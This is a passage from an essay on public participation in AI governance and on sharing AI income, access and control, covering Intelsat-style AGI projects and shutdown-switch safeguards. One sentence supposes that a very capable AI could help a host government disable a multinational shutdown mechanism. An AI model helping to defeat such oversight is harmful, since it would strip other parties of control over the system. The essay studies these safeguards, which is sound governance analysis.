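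Researchers and an automated system turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. It rejected a proposal to allow more political content tailored to particular people, despite substantial support, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It also postponed allowing erotica for consenting adults.

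OpenAI had a good reason to reject tailored political content, because participants had judged one conversation at a time and nobody had asked them to consider the effect of a campaign sending millions of personalised messages. But the company alone decided that this reason was good enough, and it didn't ask participants whether it would change their minds. It also didn't check that the final proposals matched what participants had meant.

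The same participants had also rated and written criteria for good responses, which OpenAI published in January 2026. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, each rated from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt. To test whether the criteria predict what people like, the researchers asked 982 people, including 297 newcomers, to rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the response that better met the criteria in a little over 60% of comparisons, while the criteria matched the crowd's combined ranking for about 75% of pairs.

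The shorter version can also omit disagreements among participants. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the model should avoid religious commentary unless the user requested it, while another was that it should include relevant Islamic context. The short list includes neither. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the list often reflects the dominant views among participants, and they offer the data for studying disagreement, not as rules for OpenAI's models.

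### Asking people after they have discussed the question

Meta's Community Forums use Deliberative Polling, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the late 1980s. Organisers survey participants, give them a chance to learn about the issue and discuss it in small groups, and then survey them again.

In October 2023, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should interact with people, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024). A year later, 887 people from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa considered how far AI agents should personalise their behaviour and act without being asked, at another forum listed in Meta's *Community Forums*. In November 2025, participants in a forum on AI wearables discussed the trade-offs of sharing data with the devices.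 The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) also reports who participants thought should decide where people may use AI glasses, and compares participants with a control group.

Surveying people before and after giving them information is a modest, observable way of asking what they would want if they knew more. Participants report any change of mind themselves, so nobody has to trust an AI's account of what they would want. The organisers still influence the result through the information they provide and the questions they ask.

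Meta says it works with teams across the company so that the findings "inform product and policy decisions". Rose, one of the organisers at Meta, told Democracy Technologies that the company was still working out how best to use such input but that "the commitment is very real". Broxmeyer (2024), a governance director at Meta, writes in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that the company publishes the results so that other companies, researchers and governments can use them. Publication lets outsiders compare the results with what Meta does next, but it doesn't oblige Meta to follow them.

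### Drafting a statement that a group can accept

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler and colleagues, 2024) describes the "Habermas Machine", which uses AI to help people agree. The name refers to Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who studied how people can reach agreement through reasoned discussion.

Each member of a small group first writes an opinion on a question. A language model uses these opinions to draft several statements that the whole group might support. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, unlike a standard reward model, which does not make a separate prediction for each person. A voting rule then combines the predictions to find the most widely acceptable drafts. The members respond with criticisms, which the language model uses to write and rank a new set of drafts.

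The researchers tested the system with 5,734 people, mostly in small British groups that discussed divisive subjects such as Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and, according to the paper's abstract, rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after using the system, while groups whose members only read one another's opinions were not. The statements also gave prominent space to dissenting views instead of repeating the majority's view.

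This is good evidence that AI can summarize a group's common ground better than a person can, at least in groups like these, but weaker evidence that AI is the better mediator. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. A human mediator can encourage a quiet member to speak or help opponents trust each other, and a comparison of written statements captures little of that. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that researchers have done relatively little empirical work on how well language models support deliberation.

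A statement can also win approval by leaving out what people disagree about. The 100 people who disagreed about medical research, clean energy and education might all endorse a promise to "support health, energy and learning fairly" and still not know how to divide the budget. A system designed to maximize approval may favor such statements. Criticism from members can make a statement more specific, but only if they would rather expose a disagreement than finish with a consensus.

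### Whether the public's answer binds anyone

Ovadya and colleagues offer a way to compare these trials by how much power the developer gives up. Their Democracy Levels framework describes how control passes from a body that decides alone, such as a company, to a democratic process. It was inspired by the levels of automation for self-driving cars, which describe how control passes from a human driver to a machine.

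| Level | Role of the public process | Trials at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None: the developer decides alone | None |
| 1 | It informs the developer, which chooses when to ask, what to ask and how to use the answer | Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Meta's |
| 2 | It writes a usable rule that takes effect unless the developer amends or vetoes it by a method fixed beforehand | None |
| 3 | It makes a binding decision, provided that the decision is feasible and within its remit | None |
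| 4 | It also starts automatically when an agreed condition is met | None |
| 5 | It also decides when and how to use public processes | None |

Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's trial and Meta's forums at Level 1. OpenAI's effort belongs there too. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that many changes have come from public feedback, but staff from several departments approve the final text. The Habermas Machine has no level because it is a tool that a process at any level could use. In the British experiments, the groups' statements didn't decide anything.

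Anthropic could have reached Level 2 with almost the same procedure if it had set its criteria for merging, rewriting and rejecting statements beforehand. A binding promise to adopt the result would have taken it to Level 3. The main obstacle was therefore the company's unwillingness to commit itself, not a lack of technology.

Meta has already given up more control than this in another area. Its Oversight Board makes binding decisions about whether individual posts stay on its platforms, which Ovadya and colleagues place at Level 4. The Board's broader policy advice is only Level 1, and Meta didn't design the Board to be representative of the public. A company can evidently hand over regular decisions when each one is small, but we can't infer much from this about whether it would hand over large ones.

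Ovadya and colleagues warn that a binding process can lock in a bad decision if participants are uninformed, unrepresentative or easy to manipulate. If OpenAI's survey had been at Level 3, the company might have had to allow tailored political messages even though participants had barely considered the issue. Level 2 would have suited that case better, because OpenAI could have announced in advance that it would veto any change that made mass manipulation easier. Outsiders could then have judged whether it applied that rule honestly.

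### Objections and replies

Using only 1,000 people to represent humanity is less of a problem than critics often suggest. In a random sample of that size, the share of people who hold a view will usually be within about 3 percentage points of the true figure, whether the population is a million or eight billion. But the samples in these trials weren't random, and small subgroups are hard to measure. Outside the United States, OpenAI had an average of about 37 participants per country, which would give a margin of error of 16 points even with random selection. OpenAI also left out everyone who can't read English.

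Anthropic's participants were all American, and Huang and colleagues say that other populations might choose different principles. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports wide variation in preferences among 15,000 people from representative samples in five countries. Larger samples can measure such differences more accurately, but they can't determine how to settle them in a single model.

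Organisers also influence the result by choosing the questions. OpenAI selected the prompts and the responses, and Meta chose the subjects of its forums. Huang and colleagues reply that their 21 example statements probably made little difference among 275, and they published the data so that others could check. The influence of their decisions about which statements were relevant is harder to rule out. They removed the statement that AI should report illegal activity because a chatbot of the time couldn't do so. An AI agent that can send emails could report it, so the statement would now raise a serious question about surveillance.

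The most damaging objection is that the trials have mostly been about a chatbot's manners, such as how respectful, neutral or personal it should be. Ovadya and colleagues think the case for democratic decisions is strongest when a choice has large effects on other people who can't easily opt out, such as how safe a model must be before release or whether AI agents may replace human workers. None of the three companies put either question to its participants. Tailored political content was the topic closest to a question about power, and OpenAI overruled its participants on it.

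This helps explain why critics dislike calling such exercises "democratic". Henrik Skaug Sætra, Harald Borgebund and Mark Coeckelbergh have argued that AI researchers use the language of democracy too loosely. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) makes a related complaint that people in earlier projects gave input but had no power over the final model. Ovadya and colleagues define a democratic process as one in which participants have a kind of equality at an essential stage, and acknowledge that democracy often also includes rights, the rule of law, and checks and balances. They hope their levels will expose organisations that claim to be more democratic than they are. But a company can meet their definition and still ignore the outcome of the process, so anyone who calls a process democratic should also give its level.

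Ovadya and colleagues argue, against critics who might prefer governments to make these decisions, that regulation is necessary but insufficient, because companies have more of the relevant information and can act faster, and because AI's effects cross borders. They add that some governments are undemocratic. These are good reasons to experiment inside companies, but a company can end a voluntary forum if it changes its mind, which it can't do with a law.

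### How far this is from directing a pool

The trials show that ordinary people can produce principles clear enough to train a model on, and that following those principles need not make the model less capable. But they are far from showing that the public could decide how to use pooled capability. They leave open whether people can settle a dispute in which somebody loses something important, and whether the holder of a powerful system would obey their decisions.

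Anthropic's participants disagreed very little. On a typical statement, the gap between agreement and disagreement was about 75 percentage points (for example, 85% agree, 10% disagree and 5% pass). People also had little to gain by lying about how polite they wanted a chatbot to be. A vote on who receives scarce computing power would give them strong reasons to vote strategically, and no voting rule can prevent strategic voting in general.

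The gap in authority is just as large. Level 1 isn't enough for pooling, because the developer can ignore the answer. Even Level 3 would let the holder avoid an unwelcome answer by never asking the question. A real pool would need at least Level 4 for its most important decisions, with agreed events, such as a plan to train a much more capable model, automatically triggering a public decision. It would also need someone able to stop a holder who ignored the result.

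A developer could run a more demanding trial without handing over a frontier model. It could set aside a fixed amount of computing power, commit beforehand to allocate it as a representative group decides, and invite hospitals, schools and laboratories to compete for it. An independent data-centre operator could control the machines, so that the developer couldn't simply take the computing power back if it disliked the decision.

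## Sharing income, access and control separately

A developer could share control over part of its computing power by letting a public group allocate it, and keep control of the rest. Other proposals share the profits, or access to the models, without sharing control. These proposals may be easier to agree on than a full pool because the developer gives up less.

### Income without capability

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed one way to share income in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). An AI company would promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits for the common good, and would make the promise before it knew whether it would earn them. The promise would be legally binding, but only on companies that chose to sign.

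Suppose a company earned $1 trillion in a year and had to share 10% of it. Dividing the $100 billion among 8 billion people would give each person $12.50, which could help the very poorest but wouldn't replace anyone's wages. Dividing it among Americans alone would give each about $300.

OpenAI prefers a national scheme, which it set out in April in its policy paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). According to The Next Web (2026), the paper suggests taxes on automated labour and a public wealth fund that AI companies would help to start. *OpenAI unveils new deal blueprint for superintelligence* adds that the benefits would go directly to all citizens, regardless of wealth. Such a fund would need about $8.4 trillion to pay every American $1,000 a year from a 4% return.

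These are a company's recommendations, and Congress would have to pass a law to create the fund or the taxes. OraCore's *OpenAI’s public wealth fund pitch could reshape AI gains* says the idea had entered political discussion by early June, and lists Bernie Sanders's proposal for a 50% stock tax as a more aggressive alternative. OraCore is a minor technology site, so both claims need confirmation.

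People who receive income but hold no AI capability have bargaining power only if the payer needs something from them. In the bargaining model described earlier, what a party can demand depends on what each side would get without a deal. A company that can run its AI without the recipients, and can stop paying them without losing anything, has no reason to offer them anything. Citizens who receive a government dividend are better placed than people relying on a company's promise, because they can vote out a government that cuts the dividend, as long as elections still decide who governs. Money also gives people some power as customers if several companies sell AI services. If the payer is the only seller, they have to accept its terms.

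Some people might accept this dependence if AI made everyone rich enough. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) imagines someone who owns 1,000 galaxies and gives away 0.1% of them, enough for every person alive to have ten solar systems. But he notes that such wealth may never materialise, that generous people may change, and that some people care about having more than others. The recipients would still depend on the owner's goodwill.

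### Access to computing power and models

People could instead receive an allotment of computing power, sometimes called universal basic compute. A central operator would keep the machines, and each person would choose what to run on their share. Each share would be small. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield estimates that a data centre for the largest training run possible by 2030 would use 5 gigawatts of electricity and tens of millions of advanced chips. Divided among 8 billion people, this is about 0.6 watts each, or one chip for every few hundred people. That is enough to use a finished model but not to train a new one, so allotments would distribute the use of AI but leave its development to whoever can assemble huge numbers of chips.

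Many people would want to sell their allotments of computing power. Someone with little use for theirs might prefer to buy medicine, and a hospital might want more computing power. But if a few buyers acquired most of the allotments, everyone else would be left with only income, and the capability would be concentrated again.

This could happen even if all the sellers would have been better off keeping their allotments. Suppose 1,000 people can each gain $100 by selling, but each sale strengthens a dominant buyer enough to cost every one of them 20 cents. Each person is $99.80 better off selling than not selling, whatever the others do. But if all 1,000 sell, each gains $100 and loses $200.

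The operator could let people sell a year's computing power but not their future allotments, so that they could change their minds the next year. A similar rule might have protected the Russians who sold their vouchers in the 1990s. The operator could also cap how much anyone may buy, although buyers could evade the cap by using intermediaries.

People could also combine their allotments for a common project. This would be technically easier than pooling privately owned machines, since the operator already runs all the computers and would need only each person's instruction. Each person would still be tempted to free ride on the others' contributions.

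Letting many firms adapt and sell a single developer's model is another way to widen access. Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and sends the fuel to power stations under international inspection. An AI project would securely transfer its model to licensed companies or public agencies in each participating country, which would adapt it to local needs and sell access. Inspectors would check that nobody copied the model or gave it dangerous capabilities.

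Customers could then choose among firms with different prices and values. But every firm would depend on one supplier, which could ruin a licensee by withholding the next model. Each licensee would also be another place from which someone could steal the model.

### Control shared among allies

Governments could share control of the capability itself. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and private companies to train the most advanced models. He thinks the members are unlikely to decide by voting or consensus, because the US government would not want others to outvote or block it. It would make the decisions itself after consulting its allies, which could object or leave.

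Belfield's model for an allied AI project is the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States led and its allies helped to fund. Allies joined at different tiers, depending partly on how much they paid, and their tier affected which technology they received, which contracts they could bid for and how soon they got access. The programme also became notorious for delays and cost overruns. Relying on his own judgment rather than measurements, Belfield ranks an allied project above a private or purely national one for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding races and resisting misuse. He ranks it second for security and last for feasibility.

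The right to leave gives allies some influence, because the United States depends on chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and factories in Taiwan. But a project that loses its suppliers keeps the computers it already has. If its computing power would otherwise double every year, then after a year without suppliers it will have half of what it would have had.

Proposals for a "CERN for AI" are named after the European physics laboratory where countries share the cost of machines that none of them could easily afford alone. CERN's members have paid for one particle accelerator at a time, so they could see whether each worked before funding the next. But Belfield notes that rivals can cooperate at CERN because its research has no significant military use, while advanced AI has many. Bostrom adds that an AI laboratory with staff from around the world would struggle to keep out spies. It would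 also do nothing by itself to stop companies or governments from running rival projects.

### What Intelsat did

Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network, had a commercial purpose and gave its members votes. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts how the United States and a small group of allies set it up in 1964, two years after Congress committed the country to a global system. By 1969, the network reached every inhabited continent.

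Each country's votes depended on how much it was expected to use the network, and the United States had 60.1%. Important decisions required American support and another 12.5% of the votes, so at least some European members had to agree. For some of these decisions, such as budgets and launches, the 12.5% requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5% between them, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently.

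The United States got these favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them later. The new agreements, which took effect in 1973, limited it to 40% of the votes and required the American company that managed the network to hand over that role. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001, when it faced growing competition and the Cold War was over.

Intelsat is good evidence that a leading country will sometimes give up formal control of an important technology. But everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. Forethought points out that the United States might be less willing to give up formal control of AI if its lead were growing. AI also has more important military uses, and armed forces had their own satellite systems outside Intelsat.

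### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies this model to AGI, which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies to develop the AI, and members would promise not to train frontier models outside the project without its permission.

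| Shareholders | Share of ownership |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% |

Countries would vote in proportion to their shares, while companies would get profits but no votes. The United States could make most decisions alone, but major ones, such as when to deploy a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine).

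The requirement for six founders is the more important safeguard. If companies bought the entire 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the votes, enough to satisfy the two-thirds rule alone. The main proposal includes the founders' requirement, but the attached draft treaty omits it, so a government that signed the treaty as written might find that its consent was unnecessary.

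Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they accepted the limit on training and did not attack members. They would get cheap but restricted access to the AI, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Outside countries that did not meet both conditions would be shut out of AI-related trade.

Half of the 10% reserved for countries in good standing would be divided equally among them, and the other half by population. If the project paid out $1 trillion in profits and all 193 members of the United Nations qualified, each country would get about $260 million plus $6.25 per inhabitant. A country of 10,000 people would receive about $26,000 per person, and one of 1.4 billion about $6.40.

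The draft treaty has no procedure for leaving, but it requires permanent arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. This copies Intelsat's promise to renegotiate, although by then the United States could be much stronger than its partners.

Forethought is more favourable to this project than its 2024 analysis was to a single Western project, because a coalition could restrain the American government. It remains unsure, since the project would still concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. The project might also fund training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, which would bring AGI sooner. Forethought would accept this if the project gained a large enough lead to slow down at the most dangerous moments.

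### Open investment

Bostrom's Open Global Investment would leave development to one or more companies. People, pension funds and governments worldwide could buy shares, and the government of the country where a company was based would regulate it. Bostrom describes this as close to the status quo and says he doesn't put it forward with high conviction.

His example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the first class, while the others might be open only to citizens of countries that accept common rules for responsible AI. No country could own more than perhaps 20% of the company. A shareholder's portion of the votes could then be very different from their portion of the profits. If every share earned the same profit and there were 999 one-vote shares for each 1,000-vote share, holders of the 1,000-vote shares would receive 0.1% of the profits but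 have just over half the votes.

Shareholders could leave by selling their shares if they could find a buyer. Foreign governments could also refuse to let the company operate in their countries. The host government would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares.

Bostrom argues that open investment would be fairer than American nationalisation, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything, he puts world share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92 and a project owned equally by all Americans at 0.96. Both are extremely unequal. Under open investment, people with no savings would own nothing unless a government or charity bought shares for them.

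### Ovadya's third path

In *Reimagining Democracy for AI*, Aviv Ovadya is more concerned with who sets the rules than with who owns the machines. He proposes combining "democratic centralization" and "democratic decentralization" as an alternative to both unilateral control and unrestricted access. People would decide collectively on limits that protect everyone, such as a ban on training AI to help develop biological weapons, while users could make some other choices for themselves. He would reserve global agreements for matters that significantly affect everyone, and he leaves open whether those agreements should ban the open release of some kinds of AI.

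Assemblies chosen by lot would make the collective decisions. Each would have roughly 40 to 800 members. They would often spend 40 hours or more discussing a question with each other, with experts and with people who have a stake in it. AI could translate between members who speak different languages and suggest points they might agree on. Independent organisations would run the assemblies so that companies would not be overseeing themselves.

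An assembly could also choose the questions, which OpenAI and Meta chose themselves in their trials. Ovadya gives the example of Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium, where a small assembly chooses the questions and a larger one considers them.

### Which premises each arrangement needs

These arrangements do not depend on all five premises of the argument for pooling. Those premises are that (1) separate users reach results they would jointly reject, (2) they cannot repair those results afterwards by agreement or taxation, (3) distribution is harder to undo than pooling, (4) the holders of the pooled capability will not seize it, and (5) an acceptable procedure can decide how it is used.

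| Arrangement | Who can run the AI | Who receives the income | Who decides its use | Premises needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause or wealth fund | AI companies | Companies and the public | AI companies | 4 |
| Computing allotments | The operator, on each person's instructions | Whoever uses or sells an allotment | Each person, within the operator's rules | 4 |
| One developer with many licensees | The developer and licensees | The developer and licensees | Licensees, within the developer's limits | 3, 4 |
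| US-led partnership | The project and its licensees | Mostly the US, with shares for allies and companies | The US, after consulting allies | 1 to 4 |
| Intelsat for AGI | The project's contractors | Shareholders and countries in good standing | The US, with allies on major decisions | 1 to 5 |
| Open Global Investment | One or more companies | Shareholders and tax authorities | Companies, within government rules | 4, or 1 to 4 with a single company |
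| Ovadya's third path | Developers, and others where assemblies allow it | Left open | Assemblies on common limits, users on some other matters | 1, 3, 4, 5 |

Allotments and open investment in several companies make sense only if separate users can coordinate well enough, or if governments can repair the damage when they don't. A wealth fund relies on governments being unable to repair that damage, because a government must still be able to collect money from the owners of AI.

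### Whether the holder can rewrite the terms

All these arrangements need the fourth premise in some form, because a company can stop paying, an operator can cancel allotments, and a government can seize a project that other countries helped to fund. Ovadya experienced a mild version of this problem when a trial of public deliberation he was working on with Twitter stalled after the company changed hands in 2022.

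The stakes are much higher if the dominance doctrine is right. Amadori and colleagues explain that, on this view, an AI that automates AI research could turn even a small lead into one nobody else could close. The AI's owner could then force every other AI programme to stop, and contracts and treaties would protect others only if the owner chose to honour them.

If courts and governments can still enforce a deal, how much enforcement it needs depends on how much the holder gives up. Suppose a holder cares only about money, and would keep all the profits if it broke the deal successfully but lose everything if others stopped it. It will honor the deal only if the chance of being stopped is greater than the share it would give away. That chance would have to exceed 10% for a company that owes 10% of its profits, and 48% for the United States under the Intelsat plan, where it would give up 48%.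 Smaller concessions are therefore easier to enforce, but they leave less for everyone else. A holder that wants power for its own sake would need stronger deterrence.

One reply to the objection is to divide physical control. Forethought would put half the computing power in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. If the American government seized the machines on its territory, the other eight founders could match its computing power only if they all worked together. Belfield would keep the main machines in the United States. This might protect them better from spies, but the allies would have little to withhold except future supplies.

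Forethought would also encrypt the model's parameters and divide them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. This protects a stored model better than one in use, because the project has to unlock the parameters to run it.

The founders' leaders would also have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If any one country could use such a switch alone, it could threaten a shutdown to extract concessions from the others. Bostrom suggests that each country regularly send the data centres a signed electronic message, and that the machines run only while enough messages arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to withhold theirs to stop the machines. The host government might still be able to disable the mechanism, especially with help from a very capable AI.

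Bostrom also hopes that investors will protect the arrangement out of self-interest. Multinational companies sometimes protect expensive projects in unstable countries by making prominent local families their partners. Similarly, powerful people who own shares in an AI company would have a reason to oppose its seizure. But a government could pay its own citizens for their shares and take only foreigners' shares without payment. Investors would also have little reason to defend people who receive only a dividend or an allotment.

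A final reply is that one company or government may end up holding the capability anyway, and that an unreliable share of the income or control is better than none. This is convincing when outsiders give up nothing in return, as with a wealth fund, but less so when they have to abandon their own AI projects, because a broken promise could then leave them weaker than if they had never signed. They would be safer giving up those projects in stages, as the shared data centres and shutdown switches came into use.
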